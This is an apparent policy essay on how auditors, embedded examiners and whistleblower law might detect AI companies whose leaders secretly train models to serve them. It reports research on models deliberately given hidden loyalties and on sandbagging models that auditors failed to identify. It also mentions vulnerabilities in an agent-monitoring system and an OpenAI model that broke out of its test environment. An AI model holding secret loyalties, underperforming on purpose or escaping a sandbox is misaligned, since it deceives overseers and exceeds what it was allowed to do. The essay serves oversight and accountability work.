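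These results are slightly better for an inspector than they look, because when the danger is internal capture, the list of likely beneficiaries is short and starts with the chief executive, so an inspector can test for each name. A success rate of 10% means three revealing answers in 30 attempts, and one is enough to justify a deeper search. But the researchers knew the right answer, so they could discard false alarms by hand more easily than a real inspector could. Detection also got harder when they diluted the harmful examples with ordinary conversations. In the most diluted version, about 3% of the training data was harmful, and none of 150 attempts exposed the loyalty, even with the politician's name.

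Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how worrying the conversations were in random samples of 100. It picked out harmful examples even from heavily diluted data, though less precisely. Those examples openly encouraged extreme acts, which makes them easy to notice. Data that taught a model to tilt its advice slightly towards one person would look much blander. The inspector also needs to know that the company handed over the data it actually used.

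A disloyal model could also hide its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training on a correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove deception.

All this work used models that researchers had deliberately made disloyal, and the Qwen models are far less capable than current frontier systems. The results still indicate that an inspector who can only chat with a model will probably miss a narrow loyalty, so any law that provides for audits should also give inspectors access to the weights and training data.

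### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. In 2026 it went inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The investigation shows how much an external auditor can learn when a company cooperates, although METR was not looking for capture.

METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling its access "unprecedented". The access included test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future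 one.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was quite unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

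Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public version reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely and could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

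Redaction had mattered much less earlier in the year. In February and March, METR ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine the risk that AI agents inside those companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* notes that, apart from the exceptions it marks, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

METR's access at Anthropic let it check a public claim against a private one. Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI's boost to its research as significant but short of a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the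 private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader of the public report alone could not have reached that judgement with any confidence.

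In a similar exercise, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. An inspector cannot assume that a company's logs are complete if its monitoring has vulnerabilities that its own staff have missed.

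Two details of the Anthropic assessment would be important in a search for capture. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. There may have been an ordinary reason, but an inspector looking for an unexplained training run would need this kind of information, which a company with something to hide would refuse to share before anything else. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its AI, which METR used mostly to analyse data. This is convenient if the company is honest, but if its models were secretly loyal to its leaders, the inspector's tools could be compromised. It would be safer to use a rival developer's model.

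Elected politicians have not been able to see the redacted evidence either. Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied a week later that it could not give the committee the unredacted report (White, 2026). White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to demand the full report by subpoena, which the company could not simply decline.

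In September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they can verify its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges (2026)) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

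The published assessment partly answers Gyges, who wrote before it came out. METR openly complained about the redactions and contradicted the company on its warning threshold, and an obedient auditor would probably have done neither. But METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access, so the pressure is real. Bot Mutiny reports that one METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

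This kind of review is weakest against deliberate deception. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on drafts and other material that Anthropic shared, and METR acknowledged afterwards that its practices would not work against a developer that tried to game them. The 2026 work went much deeper but still depended on what Anthropic chose to show. A developer whose leader had captured its models would be the kind METR had warned about.

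### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the government's December announcement lists under SpaceX. The accord calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

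The original text gave no dates. The companies agreed some at a meeting with the SI Force, and the White House published them on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists five commitments:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
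| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum company standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for independent directors to meet as a committee and check compliance |

All of this is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The last item only commits a company to "aim" for a meeting. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

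The auditor's job is also vague. The company must hire an auditor by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The five commitments do not specify what records the auditor may see, whether the company may redact the findings, or whether any government body will receive them. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, which is reasonable if the problem is a careless engineering team. The arrangement is weaker if the problem is the chief executive, because the directors on the committee may depend on that person for information and the company chose the auditor.

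The accord's list of risks covers hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they were not supposed to touch. It does not require auditors to look for secret loyalties or to check what executives do with unreleased models, though an auditor might still come across such things while testing the controls. Any of the six signatories could also add these checks to its auditor's contract, which would be an easy way to show that it takes the danger seriously.

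### Examiners at nuclear plants and banks

METR's staff and the accord's auditors are private, and they have access because a company agreed to it. An embedded examiner is a government official with standing access. The proposed SAFE AI Act provides for government evaluators, and Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for putting evaluators inside AI companies. The United States has decades of experience with bank supervision and with full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants.

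| | Nuclear plants | Large banks | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal regulation | Federal law | The company's consent |
| Who controls publication | The regulator, which publishes most inspection reports | The regulator, which keeps examination reports confidential | METR, subject to Anthropic's right to redact |
| Protection against closeness | No more than seven years at one plant | Rotation of lead examiners, and a one-year wait before a senior examiner may join the bank | Disclosure of conflicts, and review by a colleague |

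The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Federal rules require the operator to give them free office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee, and forbid staff to warn each other that an inspector is coming. The ban on warnings would be worth copying at an AI company, because someone there can delete a file much faster than a plant operator can hide a leak.

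Even so, inspectors with this much access have missed serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the resident inspectors had seen warning signs, including acid deposits on the lid and clogged air monitors. These signs did not cause alarm, partly because the NRC considered the plant a good performer. The NRC's inspector general had found in 2002 that the agency let the plant postpone an inspection largely to spare its owner the cost of an early shutdown.

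Bank examiners have a similar record. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve's review that April found that supervisors were slow to recognise how vulnerable the bank was, and then did not make it fix the problems quickly enough. At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers may not have authorised. Its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, admitted in 2017 that its examiners had known as early as 2010 of 700 internal complaints related to sales incentives and had not followed them up properly.

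Reports get written about banks that collapsed, so these failures don't show the usual effect of supervision. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser tried to measure that effect in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020) by comparing the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with similar banks in other districts. The more closely supervised banks made less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. Close supervision therefore seems to make firms more careful, even though examiners sometimes miss the worst cases.

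Examiners who work closely with a company can become reluctant to challenge it. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more. Beim's 2009 report described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and avoided conflict with their own superiors. One employee told him that they could see the capture of colleagues within three weeks on the job. Examiners rely on the bank's staff every day to explain things and find documents, which makes it hard to stay suspicious of them. Companies can also influence regulators without this daily contact, through lobbying and the prospect of future jobs.

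None of these cases closely matches internal capture. The acid damage at Davis-Besse was not part of a deliberate plan, and Wells Fargo's employees were mostly cheating to keep their jobs. A chief executive who planned to seize power would know more than the examiner and have much more reason to mislead them. The examiner might help mainly by being on site. Employees would have an official nearby to talk to, and the executive would have to hide the plan from someone entitled to ask for any record.

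Rotating inspectors is the usual way to keep them from growing too close to a developer, but it requires qualified replacements. Few people can read a frontier developer's training code and judge whether it looks normal, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Ziosi and co-authors argue that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluating AI. Since working on that report, one of its writers has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

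## What whistleblower law protects

An embedded examiner learns most from employees who are willing to talk, and whistleblower law limits what the company may do to them afterwards. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that an employer may not legally punish someone for making. These laws make it less risky for an insider to tell an official something the company wants kept quiet, but they neither require anyone to speak nor stop a developer from training or releasing a model.

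Insiders often notice problems that formal checks miss. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites research on other industries in which whistleblowers exposed 40% of frauds and internal audits exposed 16.5%. Senator Chris Coons, who co-sponsors a federal bill on AI whistleblowing, has long worried that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

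The United States has no general federal protection for whistleblowers in private companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork in which Congress has protected railway workers, food company employees and others one industry at a time, and states have added laws of their own. Each of these laws has to settle five things:

- Who it covers. Some laws protect only employees, while others include contractors, former staff or volunteers.
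- What a person may report. Every law includes at least some kinds of lawbreaking, and a few also include serious danger.
- What the person must believe. They can usually be wrong, provided that someone with similar expertise could reasonably have reached the same conclusion.
- Who may receive the report. A manager or a government agency normally qualifies, and a journalist normally doesn't.
- What happens after retaliation. A court may order the company to give the person their job back, pay compensation, or both.

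A worker who fails on any of the first four gets no help from the fifth.

### California's two laws

The whistleblower chapter of California's frontier AI law, *SB 53*, defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This covers someone on a safety team. The engineer who runs training jobs, the administrator who manages accounts and the executive's assistant are the people most likely to notice internal capture, but the definition probably excludes them.

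A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk has nearly the same narrow meaning here as in the reporting duties. The employee may tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the developers' own incident reports. Any member of the public can send the office a report, but the whistleblower chapter does not protect an employee who does so.

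The law's remedies are stronger than its coverage. Once an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, the company must meet a much higher standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. A judge can grant a temporary order while the case continues, must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees, and can award legal fees. An appeal does not suspend the order. In a case of capture, this matters because an employee who stays in the job may keep access to the evidence.

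Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update whoever made the report every month, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company need not share the disclosure with that person. Ganz and Koch propose a channel independent of executives and company lawyers, ideally with a direct route to the board. Their version is safer because a chief executive who does not receive a report may still manage the people who handle it.

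An earlier draft of SB 53 protected more people, including contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, a scope the Institute for Law & AI called close to ideal. The California Legislature's official analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, dates major Assembly amendments to 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before the governor signed the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports critics' complaint that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards they had wanted.

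The criticism about eligibility is right, since the enacted text omits contractors and advisers. But the bill improved in some ways after the Institute reviewed it. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50, and the ban on silencing staff, which had applied only to rules, regulations and policies, now applies to contracts too.

Employees outside the narrow group that SB 53 covers still have protection under an older California statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves for them. Section 1102.5 protects any employee in California who reasonably believes that the company has broken a federal, state or local law and reports this to a government agency or a suitable person inside the company. A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own safety framework, so an ordinary engineer could report, for example, that an executive had bypassed an access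 rule in the framework. If the employer punishes someone within 90 days of such a report, California law presumes retaliation, though the employer can rebut this.

Section 1102.5 has two large gaps. It generally does not protect independent contractors, and it does not protect a report of danger when no law appears to have been broken.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

General whistleblower statutes in New York and Illinois fill one or both of these gaps. The European Union has a whistleblower directive, which each member state must write into its own law.

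| Law | Who it protects | What they may report | Who may receive it outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees in certain safety roles | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General and federal authorities |
| California section 1102.5 | Employees | A breach of any law or regulation | Government and law enforcement agencies |
| New York Labor Law section 740 | Employees and individual contractors, current or former | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies |
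| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | Public bodies |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, shareholders, volunteers and others | A breach of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | National authorities, EU bodies and sometimes the public |

New York normally expects workers to try to tell their employer before they go to a public body. They can skip this step in several situations, including when they reasonably believe a supervisor would destroy evidence or that serious danger is imminent. Without those exceptions, the rule would give an executive a warning and time to delete records. Illinois requires only a good-faith belief in the danger. Neither law gives much protection to most people who build frontier models, because they work in California.

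The EU directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, and its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it. An employer that punishes someone who has reported must show that it had another reason. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. SB 53 sets no comparable deadline for the Attorney General.

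In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool that lets people connected with a developer report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Ganz and Koch, who both advised on it, call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. Someone in San Francisco could use it too, but the directive works through the laws and courts of member states, so an American employee fired in California might struggle to get a remedy under it.

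### The proposed federal act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a broader bill on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI-related breach of federal law or a security lapse that might let someone obtain state-of-the-art AI. It would also protect those who report a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress or someone inside the company with authority to act.

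A worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could sue in federal court if the Secretary had not reached a final decision within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses.

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (July 2026), Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues reviewed the bill clause by clause for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the research group CARMA. They support the bill but want several changes, including one on back pay. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares that an employee has yet to earn. Self-reported figures put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity, so an employee would want to know the answer before deciding whether to report an executive. The bill also does not provide for temporary orders like those California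 allows, or stop a company from withdrawing its support for a foreign employee's visa.

The bill's omission of outside evaluators is more serious. It defines an employer as someone who pays the person for their work. METR took no payment for its investigation of Anthropic, so a METR researcher who reported something to a regulator would be protected from retaliation by METR but probably not by Anthropic. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the law to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

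They also object that the clause on lawbreaking covers only federal law, although most American rules written for frontier developers are state laws. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to show that the conduct also broke federal law or posed a substantial and specific danger.

Congress has been slow to act on the bill. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, still listed the bill's referral to a committee in May 2025 as the latest action. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", which leaves it available for a later vote. A House discussion draft dated 2 June, the *Great American Artificial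 Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also has whistleblower provisions.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. Democrats take over the majority that month, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). The change should matter less for this bill than for most AI legislation because the bill has sponsors in both parties.

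### Danger that breaks no law

The main dispute over these laws is whether they should protect someone who reports a serious danger when nobody has broken a law. This matters for internal capture because no American statute specifically forbids a company from training a model to favour its own chief executive. If the company lied to customers about the model, that could be fraud, but an engineer who has seen only the training data may not know what the company told them.

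*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) argues for protection using a hypothetical company whose own tests show that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and misdescribes the test results. A prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but the legal position before one is uncertain. An employee who quietly told a government agency might have no recourse if the company fired them.

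They also point to Napster, the music-sharing service that started in 1999. Courts took years to decide whether it and its successors were legal, and AI is changing faster than music sharing did. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is also unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had warned a government body about that risk in advance.

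Employers have two reasonable concerns. The first is trade secrets. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a competitor could hire one well-placed employee and learn how to build it. Details of a dangerous capability could also help a hostile government reproduce it. The second is that "danger" is vague. People who work on AI disagree sharply about its risks, so a company might fear that any employee who disliked a product launch could claim protection.

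Whistleblower laws usually address vagueness with the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which has applied to federal employees for decades. In their *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* comments (2025), Bullock and Arnold list similar wording for railway workers and for employees in Illinois. They expect the federal bill's version to exclude fears of highly speculative future harm. That should reassure employers, but it creates a problem for reporting capture, whose early signs may look speculative. An unexplained training run is specific enough, but the danger becomes obvious only once someone works out what the run is for.

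Limiting who may receive a report addresses most of the concern about leaking secrets. The federal bill protects disclosures to officials and to people inside the company, so an employee could not give technical files to a competitor and claim protection. Bullock and Arnold also want a secure government hotline or office with procedures for acting on reports. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that lawmakers could protect reports of danger only when employees send them to such an office. This is a sensible compromise because officials can keep reports of danger confidential as easily as reports of crime.

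The bill still needs a matching rule on trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. The bill forbids retaliation but doesn't add immunity for such reports, so a former employee sued over trade secrets might have to persuade a court that the lawsuit was retaliation.

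The wording about a failure to "appropriately respond" is also a problem. Gitau and colleagues argue that it makes the whistleblower prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, which no comparable statute requires. An employer could point to almost any response, however superficial. They would delete the phrase and protect reports of the danger itself. In a case of capture, the person in charge of the response may have created the danger, which weakens the possible defense that the phrase gives companies a chance to fix problems first.

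Another possible test is whether the company broke its own policies. A California working group seemed to suggest this in 2025, and Bullock and Arnold objected that it would discourage companies from adopting strict policies. SB 53 reduces this problem but does not remove it, because employees can report a breach of the company's published framework, and a vague framework gives them less to report.

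### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave its employees another route to legal protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron accounting scandal, may protect staff of publicly traded AI companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or breaches of the securities regulator's rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the act also protects employees of a public company's contractors.

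These laws do not cover danger alone, so an insider has to connect it to what the company told investors. Suppose a listed developer states in a filing that several people must approve any change to its models, and an executive secretly bypasses that check. The employee can report a misleading statement. Whether the statement is fraud depends partly on what the executive intended and whether investors would have cared. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that a violation occurred, but there is less to report if the company tells investors little about its controls.

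Securities law also lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pay a tipster between 10% and 30% of what it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. Bullock and Arnold count more than $2.2 billion in awards to 444 people since 2012. None of the AI-specific laws or bills offers a comparable reward, though a regulator that collects no large fines could not fund one in the same way.

### Confidentiality agreements

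Employees are unlikely to use a right to report if they think they have signed it away. Many lawmakers came to see this as a real problem because of OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements, which tied departing employees' equity to a promise not to criticise the company.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected disclosures. The federal bill would go further for the people it covers, because no contract could waive their rights or force them into private arbitration before they seek relief. The EU directive similarly bans waivers. It also shields people from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

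Gitau and colleagues point out that an unenforceable agreement can still keep people quiet. An employee who reads a broad confidentiality clause may not know that a court would refuse to apply it, and few want to pay a lawyer to find out. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 addresses this by making it unlawful to impede someone from contacting the agency, even if the attempt fails. The SEC has used the rule against contracts whose wording might discourage a report. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to include an equivalent rule.

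These rules override an agreement only for disclosures the law protects, so a former employee who criticises the company on social media could still break a non-disparagement clause. American laws of this kind also generally don't treat an outside evaluator as an official recipient of disclosures. One of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 reported that the company had objected to how they had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator.

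The EU directive protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public. Gitau and colleagues recommend that American law also protect people who go public when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent. In a guide published the same month, Ganz and Koch advise against this protection because it would be unprecedented in the United States, although both also worked on the analysis that recommends it.

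### When the information is classified

In the United States, only the government can classify information, and only if it owns or controls the information or someone produces it for the government. Most of a developer's internal records are therefore not classified, but a model adapted for an intelligence agency may be. An employee who reveals classified details of such work to a journalist, or to a state official without clearance, may commit a crime. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

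The remaining channels are federal. An employee can go to the inspector general of the agency concerned, an official who investigates wrongdoing there and has staff with the necessary clearances. For intelligence work, an employee can also go to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. If someone reports an "urgent concern", the inspector general has 14 days to judge whether it is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress.

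Federal contractors' employees already have some protection, including for reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. One statute covers civilian agencies and another defence. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), that would replace "employee" in the defence statute with "protected individual". It was on the list for the House floor on 30 November, according to Newsroom America (2026). Intelligence agencies have separate rules, which the executive branch enforces itself, and whistleblowers have no right to sue under them in an ordinary court. These channels are therefore weakest when officials are cooperating with the insider who has captured the model.

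### A contractor finds a hidden change

Suppose a large, publicly traded developer hires an independent contractor to prepare training data. The contractor finds an executive's written order to add examples that will teach the next model to steer government customers towards the executive's business interests. The company has not released the model and nobody has been hurt. The contractor gives a copy of the order to the state's attorney general, or to the AI Office if the work is in Europe. The company learns of this and ends the contract a week later.

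| Law | Is the contractor protected? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | It covers only employees in certain safety roles |
| California section 1102.5 | Perhaps | The contractor must legally count as an employee and reasonably believe that the order broke a law |
| New York | Perhaps | It covers contractors, but the order must look illegal or dangerous to public health or safety |
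| Illinois | Perhaps | The contractor must count as an employee |
| EU directive | Probably, for work in Europe | It covers contractors, and the order may breach the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Securities law | Perhaps | The contractor must connect the order to a deception of investors, and courts may not treat an independent contractor as an employee |
| Federal contractor statutes | Perhaps | The work must fall under a federal contract, and the wording favours employees |
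| Federal AI bill | Probably, if Congress passes it | It covers contractors and dangers to national security |

The contractor may count as an employee under California law. For most jobs, the state presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. Preparing training data is plainly part of an AI developer's business. A contractor found to be an employee could use section 1102.5, but would still need to identify a law that the executive seemed to be breaking, such as one against defrauding the government.

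SB 53 would cover a full-time employee on the safety team who found the same order, but it might not protect a report about the order itself, because skewed advice to officials may not count as a catastrophic risk. The employee would have a stronger claim to protection for reporting that the company had broken its framework or made a misleading statement about it, if either was true.

The federal bill would suit this case best, because a model secretly trained to manipulate government agencies is a plausible danger to national security. The company could still argue that it responded appropriately by opening an internal inquiry, and the contractor might have to show that the executive was running the inquiry.

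## Whether insiders speak up, and what follows

The contractor who finds the executive's order still has to decide whether to report it. That decision depends on the law and on the contractor's guess about whether anyone will act on the report and what the company will do before then. Researchers have long studied how people make this choice when they discover fraud, and since 2024 several people at AI companies have faced it too.

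### Who exposes fraud

Auditors and regulators are supposed to find corporate fraud, but other people often find it first. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. By their count, employees exposed 17%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%.

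Ganz and Koch cite a much higher figure for whistleblowers, 40%, from a 2018 law article. That figure probably counts tips of every kind, including those from customers and suppliers. It closely matches a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators, in which tips from all sources uncovered 39.1% of cases and internal audits 16.5%. In the association's 2024 survey of 1,921 cases, tips uncovered 43%, and employees sent about half of those tips. Employees' tips therefore exposed roughly 22% of the cases, which is not far from what Dyck and his co-authors found.

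Both samples contain only frauds that came to light. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many stay hidden. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients faced much closer scrutiny, and more of their old frauds surfaced. This increase suggested that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. If employees expose 17% of that third, they expose about 6% of all frauds, though this figure is rough because it combines two separate estimates. A tip also achieves nothing if officials ignore it, as the SEC did with repeated warnings about the investment manager Bernard Madoff.

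### Rewards and retaliation

Money makes employees more willing to report. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company has cheated the federal government can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. Such suits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and his co-authors found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where these suits were not available. Health care differs from those industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

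Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos addressed that problem in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). They used appeal court rulings that made the suits more attractive in some parts of the United States than in others. Stronger incentives led to more suits, and a larger share of them settled. If the extra money had mainly attracted people with weak claims, that share should have fallen.

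Employees who report misconduct still often suffer for it. In Dyck's first study, 82% of the employees who were publicly named alleged that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's 2021 survey, 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had faced retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Workers' own accounts of retaliation can include anything from a cold manager to a dismissal, so these percentages do not measure how many people lost their jobs.

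Few of those who complain of retaliation win. The law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 government decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (*Unfulfilled Expectations*, 2007). Only 3.6% of employees won at the first stage, and 6.5% of those who appealed to an administrative judge won. Many lost because the act did not cover them or their employer, so no one properly examined whether the company had retaliated. Congress has since widened the act, and other complainants got something through settlements. But AI law could have the same problem, because it also covers some workers and leaves out others who see the same evidence.

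### Why fraud may be a poor guide

Fraud investigators know what a false invoice looks like, but an engineer who comes across a strange training run may have no comparable standard, because developers run odd experiments every day. Fraud also tends to leave a victim who is missing money, whereas a government agency that receives slightly skewed advice may never notice.

Fraud investigators can also usually take their time. The typical case in the 2024 survey had gone on for a year before anyone detected it. A court can still punish an embezzler after a year, but by then a secretly loyal model might have helped train its successor.

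Other differences make AI staff more likely to speak up. They have skills that other employers want, and many chose the work because they worry about AI. Dissent is also fairly normal among them. According to the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published the letter after the company dismissed them in October 2026.

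The fraud figures probably overstate the chance that an employee would notice a careful capture, since few people would see any part of it. But AI staff who were sure a capture was happening may be more willing to report it than those figures imply.

### Reporting inside the company

Most whistleblowers try their employer first. About 75% of the people who received SEC awards in the 2021 fiscal year had already raised the problem internally, according to agency figures cited in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's newsletter, *INSIDE AI #16* (2025). Internal reporting works well when managers want to know about problems. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied about a thousand American companies and found that those whose staff used internal reporting systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle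 them. However, well-run companies may be better at both encouraging reports and staying out of court. In a case of capture, an internal report could warn the culprit.

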